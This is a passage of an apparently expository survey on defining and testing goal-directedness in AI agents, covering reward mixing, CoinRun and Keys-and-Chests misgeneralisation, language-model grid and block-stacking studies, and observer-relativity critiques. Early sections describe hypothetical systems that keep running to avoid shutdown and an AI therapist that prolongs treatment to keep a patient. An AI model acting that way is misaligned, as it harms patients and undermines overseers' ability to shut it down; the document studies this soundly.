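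Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends 98% of its time in the common state, but its occasional visits to the terminal state raise its average reward to ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state gets −1 at every step, which is the lowest average reward any policy can get.

Now suppose the designers know that the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, and they set the instrumental state's reward to 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, the average is 1.03 for an agent that always moves on and 5 for one that stays in the instrumental state. The trained agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true average reward is −1. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state would have the same effect, although the terminal state is worth 100.

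The general result concerns a reward function that mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state under the best policy:

(1 − w) × r + w × V,

where w is between 0 and 1. In the example, the value of the instrumental state is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the terminal state is only one move away. A weight of just over 2% on V is enough to make the agent stop there. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive weight, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough.

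V is closely related to the utility function in the proof about pseudo-terminal goals, since both value a mediator by what usually follows it. Replacing the original utility function was harmless in that proof because the agent had no decisions left after reaching the mediator. In the three-state environment, the agent still has to decide whether to move on, and the value of 97 is calculated on the assumption that it will. Rewarding the agent for that value gives it a reason to stay instead.

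Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem by subtracting 97 when the agent leaves the instrumental state as well as adding 97 when it arrives. For an agent that stayed, the two would cancel at every step, leaving only the true reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues cite a related finding by Knox and colleagues, who base each action's reward on how much worse it is than the best action. This preserves the optimal policies if the numbers are exactly right, but agents in Knox and colleagues' experiments did poorly when the numbers were only approximate.

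This kind of mixing can easily happen when designers learn a reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the algorithm learns V instead of r, up to a constant. With ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst possible result in the three-state environment whenever M is more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of r and V.

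Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of environments that make the mistake serious. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their own reward is well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to rarely be an exact mixture of r and V. They rely on examples for more realistic settings.

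One example comes from agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Atari video games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could reach the goal only once but could stay on the ladder for any length of time.

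A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder would face a similar choice. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to value the short exercises for their own sake might keep assigning them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

In the last example, people want an AI system to shut down, but its learned reward gives it credit for each step towards doing so. The system might then keep running so that it can go on taking those steps. The usual worry about shutdown is instead that a system will stay on because it needs to be running to achieve its goals.

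Environments with these two properties could also make sensitive tests of whether an agent values a subgoal for its own sake. In the three-state environment, an ideal agent that values only the terminal state will always leave the instrumental state. If it also gained as little as 1 per step from being in the instrumental state, it would stay there, even though the terminal state is worth 100. An experimenter could therefore make the end rare and the subgoal easy to hold on to, and see whether the agent leaves the subgoal.

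## What have these tests shown about neural networks and language models?

Most experiments on trained networks have used simpler methods than the causal test or maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Researchers have changed the environment after training, scored behaviour against a known goal, or looked for signs of a goal in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In the two most informative experiments on subgoals, a game-playing agent and a language model each kept collecting some keys after the keys had stopped being useful.

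### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment of agents after training. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game that Ward and colleagues later reinterpreted as a test of intention. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

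The researchers then put the coin in random places. In this example of goal misgeneralisation, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment with the same result. They found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained with the coin on the right, then continued learning on the changed levels without reward information, and came to pursue the coin. These remedies all change the policy, so they can help produce an agent that goes for coins, but they don't reveal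 what the original agent was after.

To investigate that, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's reward estimates peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

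This design can only partly distinguish an end from a subgoal. During training, moving right was a way to get the coin. After the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still moved right, so its policy was not using rightward movement as a flexible means to the coin. But because the policy was frozen, the agent may have kept moving right either because it preferred the right-hand side or out of habit. The permeable wall rules out one candidate end but doesn't show which of these two explanations is correct.

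A maze experiment shows how arbitrary a learned goal can be. An agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something about the network or the training method.

### Too many keys

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment puts a subgoal, collecting keys, in conflict with the goal it served, opening chests. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but collecting a key earns none.

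The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can use every key to open a chest. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, it has no use for a fourth key, and fetching one delays the reward. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

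This nearly cuts the link from keys to reward, at least for the surplus keys. The agent could also see the whole maze on the screen. If it had wanted keys only for the chests, and had understood the new situation, it would have left half of the keys alone. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because they are a more frequent sign of success.

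The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This counts against the idea that the agent valued having keys, because it already had those. An agent that had learned to move towards anything that looks like a key would behave this way. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep responding to a subgoal after it stops being useful, but not that the agent had come to value the subgoal for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues don't say how often each kind of behaviour occurred.

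The researchers tried to define goal misgeneralisation formally, using the comparison between agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment but its path is still more probable for an agent than for a device. They tested this definition on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to the real goal. A path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start had a probability of only 0.07. The method separates competent from incompetent behaviour, but the researchers wrote the paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

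### Can a classifier recognise a goal-directed policy?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that is easier to compute. They don't ask which goal a policy pursues. They ask whether the policy looks like the product of some reward function, and they generate examples in three ways:

- pick a policy at random;
- give every step in the environment a random reward, then find a policy that is optimal or nearly so;
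- give only a few steps a reward, then find such a policy.

The third method should produce the most far-sighted policies, because rewards may be many steps away. Xu and Rivera then train a classifier to tell two of these groups apart. If the classifier has seen equal numbers from both, and gives probability c that a policy comes from the more goal-directed group, the policy's score is

c / (1 − c).

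A policy that the classifier assigns to that group with 80% confidence scores 4, and one that it can't place scores 1.

They first scored policies in 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They solved half of the environments and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue for the classifiers was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that stayed put less, and that visited states with more onward routes, looked more goal-directed. Earlier work had linked the same features to power-seeking. The classifiers could not reliably tell policies for a few rewards from policies for many.

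In a larger test, Xu and Rivera trained 100 policies in a simulated taxi game with 500 states. Half were trained with a random reward in every state, and half with rewards in only 1% of states. A neural network did learn to separate the two groups. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in ordinary taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. When they altered policies to stay put less often, the classifiers rated these as more clearly trained on rewards in every state than the originals. The classifiers seem to have mostly detected how often the taxi stood still. Xu and Rivera call the first result evidence against their method and describe the taxi tests as inconclusive.

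In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera probed the activations of a language model. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. Xu and Rivera regard training on every token as similar to having many rewards, and training on one or ten as similar to having few. They trained a classifier on the copies' activations and tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. The classifier put the three kinds in the right order, with an accuracy of more than 70% for models trained on every token. A model trained on preferences between answers gets one signal per text, and the classifier correctly grouped it with the few-token models about 66% of the time.

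This result probably has little to do with goals. All the copies, whether trained on one token, ten tokens or every token, were learning to predict text, and nobody knows whether any of them had a goal. The classifier recognised traces of how they had been trained. Xu and Rivera admit that they have no known answer to check against, and that the classifier may have picked up quirks of fine-tuning. They tested it on only one base model.

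Their design cannot distinguish an end from a subgoal, because the score doesn't refer to any particular outcome. Comparing few rewards with many is still relevant, because if a maze has a single reward, every square on the way to it is only a subgoal, but if every square has a reward, each is partly an end. A good classifier could therefore estimate how many ends a policy has without identifying them. Theirs was not good enough for that. It grouped the ordinary taxi policies with those trained on a reward in every state, even though the game gives its one large reward only when the taxi delivers its passenger.

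### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can get a low MEG score just because it is clumsy. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

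A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did not solve the task. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10%. To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues test each step of a task separately. For example, they ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record its error. They then simulate the whole task 10,000 times with errors of that size.

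Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall, and the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two random blocks make a tower of 15.3 centimetres on average. If the simulation predicts an average of 16.9 for a model with these measuring skills, and the model's real towers average 16.5, its score is about 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
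- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both appeared to fall slightly short in information gathering and the combined task.

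The models' main weakness was measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to find the blocks' heights. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower anyway. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time, but averaging ten readings of each reduces this to about 9%.

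The models' goal-directedness did not always match their skill. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on goal-directedness because they built as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

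Models getting worse in long conversations does not fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when researchers took them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

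The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly when Everitt and colleagues counted readings or watched how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all of these results come from one simple environment, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores describe only models from early 2025.

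The study scores behaviour towards a goal that the experimenters chose, so it can't show what a model's own final goals are. A model trained to give short answers, for instance, may stop measuring because it is also pursuing brevity. But the study does compare measuring heights as the whole task with measuring them as a step in building a tower. A model that cared about accurate heights for their own sake should have measured equally carefully in both cases, and none did. This is weak evidence that the models treated accuracy as a means to an end, though losing track of a step in a longer task would produce the same pattern.

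### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored one language model's behaviour, changed its environment and probed its internal states. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid of squares to reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text and chose one of four directions.

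They began by scoring its moves on 300 grids, with ten runs on each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. On open floors, every move lay on a shortest route to the goal, but in the densest mazes only 67% did. Reflecting or rotating a grid, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model did not just favour one direction, as CoinRun's agent did.

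One experiment comes closer to the link-cutting test than any other in these studies. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it. In the other, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. They ran the model 100 times on each kind of grid.

| | Key needed for the door | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
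| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |

In most runs, the model pursued the key only when the key led to the goal, which is how an agent should treat a subgoal. The model could adjust even though its parameters were frozen, because it could see before its first move that there was no door. Langosco and colleagues' agent could also see its maze, but it had no instructions to read and had learned about keys only from mazes where they were scarce.

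The other 17% of runs are harder to interpret. Three quarters of the model's mistakes in the grid without a door were moves towards the key, so the mistakes were not random. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and does not always suppress this association. A simpler possibility is that the model misapplied the instructions, which explained keys and doors at length and stressed that it must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing that passage would help to distinguish the two explanations.

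In another variant, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If it had no preference between the routes, we would expect about 50%, and a gap this large would be unlikely by chance in 100 independent runs. But the model might have taken that route more often even without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids with no key and show that the paths differed, but they don't report how often the model took that route. The key also didn't help the model reach the goal, which it did in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it.

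The design could thus tell an end from a subgoal for an ideal agent, provided that the key is useful only for opening the door. With a real model, the experimenter also has to rule out misunderstanding. One way would be to start the model off already carrying a key, which the prompt can state in its line on whether the agent has one. If the model still walked to the second key, the goal of having a key would no longer explain its behaviour.

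### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can mislead, since a model that takes a wrong turn may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. To recover that picture, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

The best probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. Its map of the walls was imprecise, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On one grid, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39% of squares right, compared with 76% for the more flexible probe. The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may replace information about the surroundings with information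 about what to do next.

They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs more support. A wrong map will sometimes make a mistaken move look correct by chance, because two of the four directions are equally good whenever the goal lies diagonally across open floor. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often a randomly distorted map would do as well. Overall, the decoded maps also explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded maps' score above the real grid's, but some of that rise is automatic,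 because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

A second kind of probe was trained on 3,000 runs to predict the model's next ten moves together, then tested on 300 new runs. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning and 42% of the time from those recorded before, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, but got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because a path across a grid often continues in the same direction.

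A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. To test whether it does, the researchers copied activations between runs in which the model or the goal was in a different place, so that a different move was best. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, if they copied the activations for the grid or for the text just before the answer. But copying every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model another grid. The experiments therefore do not settle whether the model relies on the maps and plans that the probes found.

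The probes could not have distinguished a final goal from a subgoal. Arghal and colleagues used them only on grids with a single goal and no key, and a plan to walk to a square looks the same whether that square is the final goal or a step towards it. A more revealing experiment would train a probe to identify the square the model is heading for, then apply it to grids that contain a useless key.

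All the results come from one small model, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had also hoped to test it with parts of the grid hidden, but under those conditions it walked into walls and retraced its steps. Even a much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept heading for known dead ends. Such failures would have made it hard to conclude anything about goals.

### MEG and causal graphs remain untried on large networks

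None of these experiments calculates MEG for a network or runs Kenton and colleagues' procedure on one. MacDermott and colleagues have proposed looking for goals that concern a network's hidden states, but there is little sign that anyone has. Arghal and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work discusses MEG but mentions no such application. A likely reason, given by Xu and Rivera, is that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic settings.

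Arghal and colleagues' grids would be a reasonable place to start. The largest has only 225 squares, so finding the most random policies for a given goal would take little computation, as it did in CliffWorld. The model's own policy is harder to obtain because an observer has to estimate it from repeated runs, and ten runs per grid would give only a rough estimate. A probe could decode variables such as the goal's position from the model's hidden states, and MEG could then measure how well a preference over those variables predicts the model's moves.

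The score could distinguish the subgoal from the final goal only if the environment changed, as with the mouse and its square. If the model had a fixed preference for keys, it would have made a detour for the key in every run after the researchers removed the door, but it did so in at most 17% of them.

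## Do the criteria describe the system or the observer's choice of model?

An observer measuring how strongly a language model pursues a key on a grid must decide whether to record every square the model enters or only whether it ends up with the key. The observer must also decide whether to treat the door as an event in one run or as a rule of the game. These decisions can change the results of both the causal test and maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), so some critics conclude that the results describe the observer's model more than the system. The best reply is that observers can't choose how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, even though they choose which hypotheses to test.

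### One mouse drawn in two ways

The causal test needs a model that separates the events of a round (object-level variables) from the rules behind them (mechanism variables). MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. Their example is a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes to it. The procedure finds an agent only if the modeller includes mechanism variables, although MacDermott and colleagues regard the drawings with and without them as essentially the same causal model.

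The algorithm by Kenton and colleagues would reject the second drawing, because it checks that every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and returns an error otherwise. But the modeller still has to decide which variables are the mechanisms, and this choice can change the verdict.

A program with fixed parameters sees the cheese and walks to it. One modeller treats the cheese's location as an event that the program observes in each round. The program's rule is then "go to the cheese", which never changes, so the procedure finds no agent. Another modeller treats the location as a mechanism, because it determines whether going right leads to cheese. The program's rule is then "go right" or "go left", and it changes whenever the cheese moves. If the program also behaves the same way with cheese on both sides as with no cheese, its response meets both conditions for a terminal edge,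 and the procedure finds an agent.

The repeated game gives some guidance, because if the cheese moves from round to round, its location is an event and the first modeller is right. But the modeller has to decide how long a round lasts, and even specialists can mislabel variables. Kenton and colleagues point out that an earlier diagram of an agent whose actions a human may override caused some confusion by showing the agent's policy as if it were an object-level variable.

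MEG avoids this problem because it uses an ordinary causal graph, so both drawings of the mouse get the same score. The observer still has to choose which variables to treat as decisions and outcomes, and how finely to divide them.

### How finely to divide actions and outcomes

MEG compares a goal's predictions with uniform chance, so the score depends on which options the observer lists. In an invented example, the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always goes right. If the options are "right" and "left", the mouse scores log 2 = 0.69 nats. If another observer divides "left" into "left at a walk" and "left at a run", the same mouse takes the one best option out of three and scores log 3 = 1.10 nats.

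Even a score of zero can depend on which options the observer lists. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose a side scores zero if the options are going left and going right. If the observer splits going left into walking left and running left, the mouse still goes right half the time, but choosing uniformly among the three options would send it right only a third of the time. If it walks and runs equally often when it goes left, it scores 0.06 for pursuing cheese that it doesn't care about. The causal test does not have this weakness, because the mouse ignores the cheese's location however the observer divides its options.

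Dividing outcomes more finely can raise the score of the best-fitting goal but never lower it, because any preference for cheese over no cheese is also a preference about kinds of cheese that ranks them all equally. Suppose a mouse can choose between four doors, with cheddar behind one, brie behind another and nothing behind the other two. If it always chooses the cheddar, it scores 0.69 when the observer records only whether it gets cheese, and 1.39 when the observer records which kind. A mouse that takes cheddar and brie equally often scores 0.69 in both cases. The finer record is useful here because it distinguishes the mouse that prefers cheddar from the one that has no preference between the two cheeses.

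At the extreme, the observer counts the system's own actions as outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy can then get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A model that always picks the most probable of 50,000 tokens would score log 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token, whether or not its text made sense.

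Excluding actions from the outcomes solves only part of the problem. A mouse's paw prints in the frost show where it went almost as well as its movements do, so including them as outcomes would have nearly the same effect as including the movements. The definition gives no rule for which of these traces to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy. Two observers who record different variables can then report different scores without contradicting each other.

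### Where the agent begins and ends

The observer also has to decide which part of the world is the candidate agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments the observer makes beforehand. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, since nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. Another is which causal variables to use. The paper claims that in some cases a system counts as an agent under one plausible choice but not under another. The frozen policy seems to be such a case, since the verdict depends on whether the model includes the policy's training.

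Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. They call a choice of variables a frame and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. For example, if a modeller omits a utility, the procedure labels its causes as utilities instead. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers an agent.

An online commenter on the method raises a more practical problem: agents move, while the variables in a graph are fixed. If a modeller represents a game like *Minecraft* with one variable for the contents of each location, a mouse that crosses a room appears in one variable after another, so no single variable represents the mouse. The commenter guesses that the procedure would label everything an agent.

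This could happen if the variables left out the mouse's memory. Once the mouse learned that the cheese had moved, the rule for every square it might enter would change. But if the variables included its memory, the procedure might find no agent, because the learning would consist of ordinary events under rules that never change.

A modeller can avoid both results by using a more abstract variable, such as the direction the mouse moves, but must first identify the mouse. The experimenter also needs a clear way to change such a variable. Lifting a mouse to the right and luring it there both put it on the right but may affect its next move differently. Neither the causal test nor MEG includes a way to find suitable variables in the raw record of a game.

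Trying several boundaries can make the results less arbitrary. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) simulate rows of black and white cells that change by simple rules. They mark off a block of cells as the candidate agent, flip single cells, and track how the effects cross the boundary. They treat the boundary as the observer's choice and propose that future work check whether results hold for other plausible boundaries.

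A finding about a mouse would probably hold whether or not the observer counted the whiskers as part of the mouse. The finding that a trained program is not an agent would not hold if the observer included its training in the system, but that finding still matters to anyone who wants to know what the program will do after release.

### Cheese that isn't there

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They begin with variations on the mouse example, which they consider easily fixed technical problems.

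If the room contains no cheese, every way of walking around it is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition therefore counts any agent as directed towards anything outside its influence. This is a fair criticism of the informal definition, which is based only on how well a goal predicts behaviour. But it doesn't apply to MEG, which is zero for any outcome that a system cannot influence, as with the mouse and the rain.

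Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is the highest possible score in that room, so all behaviours are equally directed towards cheese. That is true, but the degree is zero for all of them. A bigger limitation is that a hungry mouse searching every corner would also score zero. An observer would have to put some cheese back in the room to get evidence of what that mouse is looking for.

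They next replace the mouse with a stone, and accept that MEG may already handle this case. The stone can do only one thing, so its highest possible score is log 1 = 0. But an observer could wrongly list "left", "right" and "stay" as its options. If the cheese were on the right, staying would then be one of two ways to miss it, and the stone would score log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 for avoiding cheese. This would be a factual mistake about what the stone can do. The causal test would not count the stone as an agent, just as it does not count the rock in the pipe as one.

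In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the theorem about outcomes that a system cannot affect covers this case. The theorem assumes that the graph has no path from the decision to the utility, and a modeller might draw one here. But the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true with or without the path, so the score is still zero. The score could be positive if the observer also recorded the side from which the mouse fell in, but it would then measure a different goal.

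Everitt and colleagues' measure, which compares a system's results with the best its abilities allow, would be undefined for the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might work for them. The actual, random and best possible results are all the same in these cases, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### Any cheese, or this cheese?

A stronger argument concerns how precisely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it would still go for cheese it could eat only later. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it within a certain time. For any goal, an observer can add another condition and ask whether the system wants that too. Rajcic and Søgaard think it is very difficult in general to tell such goals apart, and that the precise definitions needed to do so are impractical.

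But an experimenter could test many of these questions, for example by swapping the piece of cheese for another or delaying the meal. A tennis player who wants to win within an hour should take more risks as the hour runs out. If a goal might include any combination of ten extra conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals, but about ten experiments may be enough if the conditions don't interact and the experimenter can vary each one separately. The observer still has to think of the conditions, and there is no end to them, so experiments can rule out particular descriptions of a goal without ever producing a complete one.

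Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal need not be fully encoded inside the system. An experimenter could offer the mouse yellow wax and white cheese to see which it seeks, much as Langosco and colleagues tested whether their maze agent was following colour or shape. But if everything yellow in the mouse's world were cheese, "it seeks cheese" and "it seeks yellow things" would predict the same behaviour.

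Looking inside a system does not remove the difficulty either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. However, someone could probably tell the networks apart by giving them examples from both tasks. The failure of this kind of classifier does not show that there is no fact about what the networks had learned.

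### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that these methods fail when agents influence one another. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese and move at the same time. Each smells the cheese and observes the other's decision. The causal graph then contains a loop, so an observer can't calculate the probability of an outcome by working through the arrows in order.

The loop comes partly from the description of the example, since a mouse can't observe a move that the other is still making. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears. The causal test also allows for mice that adapt their policies to each other, as the two competing firms do.

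Reasoning about such mice can still take an enormous amount of computation. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. Whether White can force a win at chess also has an answer that is the same for every observer, although nobody has been able to compute it.

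MEG has another weakness in games. In an invented example, a cat guards one of two doors, and a mouse gets cheese if it picks the other. If the cat learns which door the mouse prefers, the mouse does best to choose at random. A mouse that has worked this out behaves just like one that doesn't care about cheese, and both score zero. The causal test can tell them apart. If the experimenter keeps the cat at the left door and both mice can learn this, the mouse that wants cheese will start using the right door every time.

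### What the observer cannot choose

Once the observer has chosen the variables and interventions, whether a policy adapts is an empirical question. An observer who expects a mouse to ignore cheese that has moved may be wrong, and redrawing the graph won't change what the mouse did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly says that formal measures of goal-directedness make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. MEG for cheese and MEG for the right-hand square measure different things, and each has a definite value in a given environment.

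A result can also depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train and a person on the platform measure different speeds for the same suitcase, and each can calculate the other's measurement. In Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, the thermometer counts as a decision only if the modeller leaves out the blueprint. They explain that the two results don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each model. It describes how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer when the blueprint is included, and which thermometers get built overall when it is left out. Causal models allow a conversion similar to the one between speeds, but mainly in one direction, because someone with the detailed model can work out what the simpler one would show, while someone with only the simpler model can't recover the details.

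Dennett defends a related view in *Real Patterns* (1991). He holds that a pattern in some data is real if it allows the data to be described more efficiently than by listing every item, even if no one has noticed the pattern. Someone who notices it can make better predictions. Dennett accepts that two observers might rely on different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is right.

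Rajcic and Søgaard think that this way of attributing goals gives up on objective measurement, because several interpretations may be equally valid. But that doesn't make all interpretations equally good. If a mouse follows the cheese when it is moved from side to side, an observer who predicts this will be correct more often than one who predicts that the mouse will always go right, whichever prediction they prefer.

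On this view, a goal can be real without being represented separately in the brain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it, citing research by El-Gaby and colleagues which found that the brains of mice encoded their progress through a task. This is a reason not to expect a neuron dedicated to a goal such as cheese, but predicting the mouse's behavior from that goal could still work.

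Others object that prediction is not explanation. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, class the causal test with approaches that model agents from the outside. They argue that such interpretations may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, from merely pursuing a goal to generating one's own goals. They are right that the test does not show what happens inside a mouse when it switches sides. But the test does more than extrapolate from past behaviour, because changing the consequences of the mouse's choice shows whether its policy depends on them.

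### Predicting behaviour in new environments

By this standard, the distinction between ends and subgoals is justified if it predicts behaviour in changed environments better than rival hypotheses of equal complexity. The predictive gain of a hypothesis about goals is how much adopting it improves prediction. The earlier calculation with two environments fitted each goal to all the data at once. A stricter test is to fit each hypothesis in one environment, then see how well it predicts behaviour in others without refitting it.

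Suppose the mouse on the ice goes right 80% of the time when p, the chance that it keeps its footing, is 0.75 and q, the chance that the cheese is on the right, is 0.9. It may want cheese, want the right-hand square for its own sake, or go right out of habit. Each hypothesis has one number that can be adjusted to fit the 80%. For the habit, it is the probability of going right, which is 80%. For the two goals, it is the rationality parameter β, which has to be 3.47 for cheese and 2.77 for the square. The table shows how often the mouse would go right under each hypothesis with these values.

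| Setting | Wants cheese | Wants the square | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
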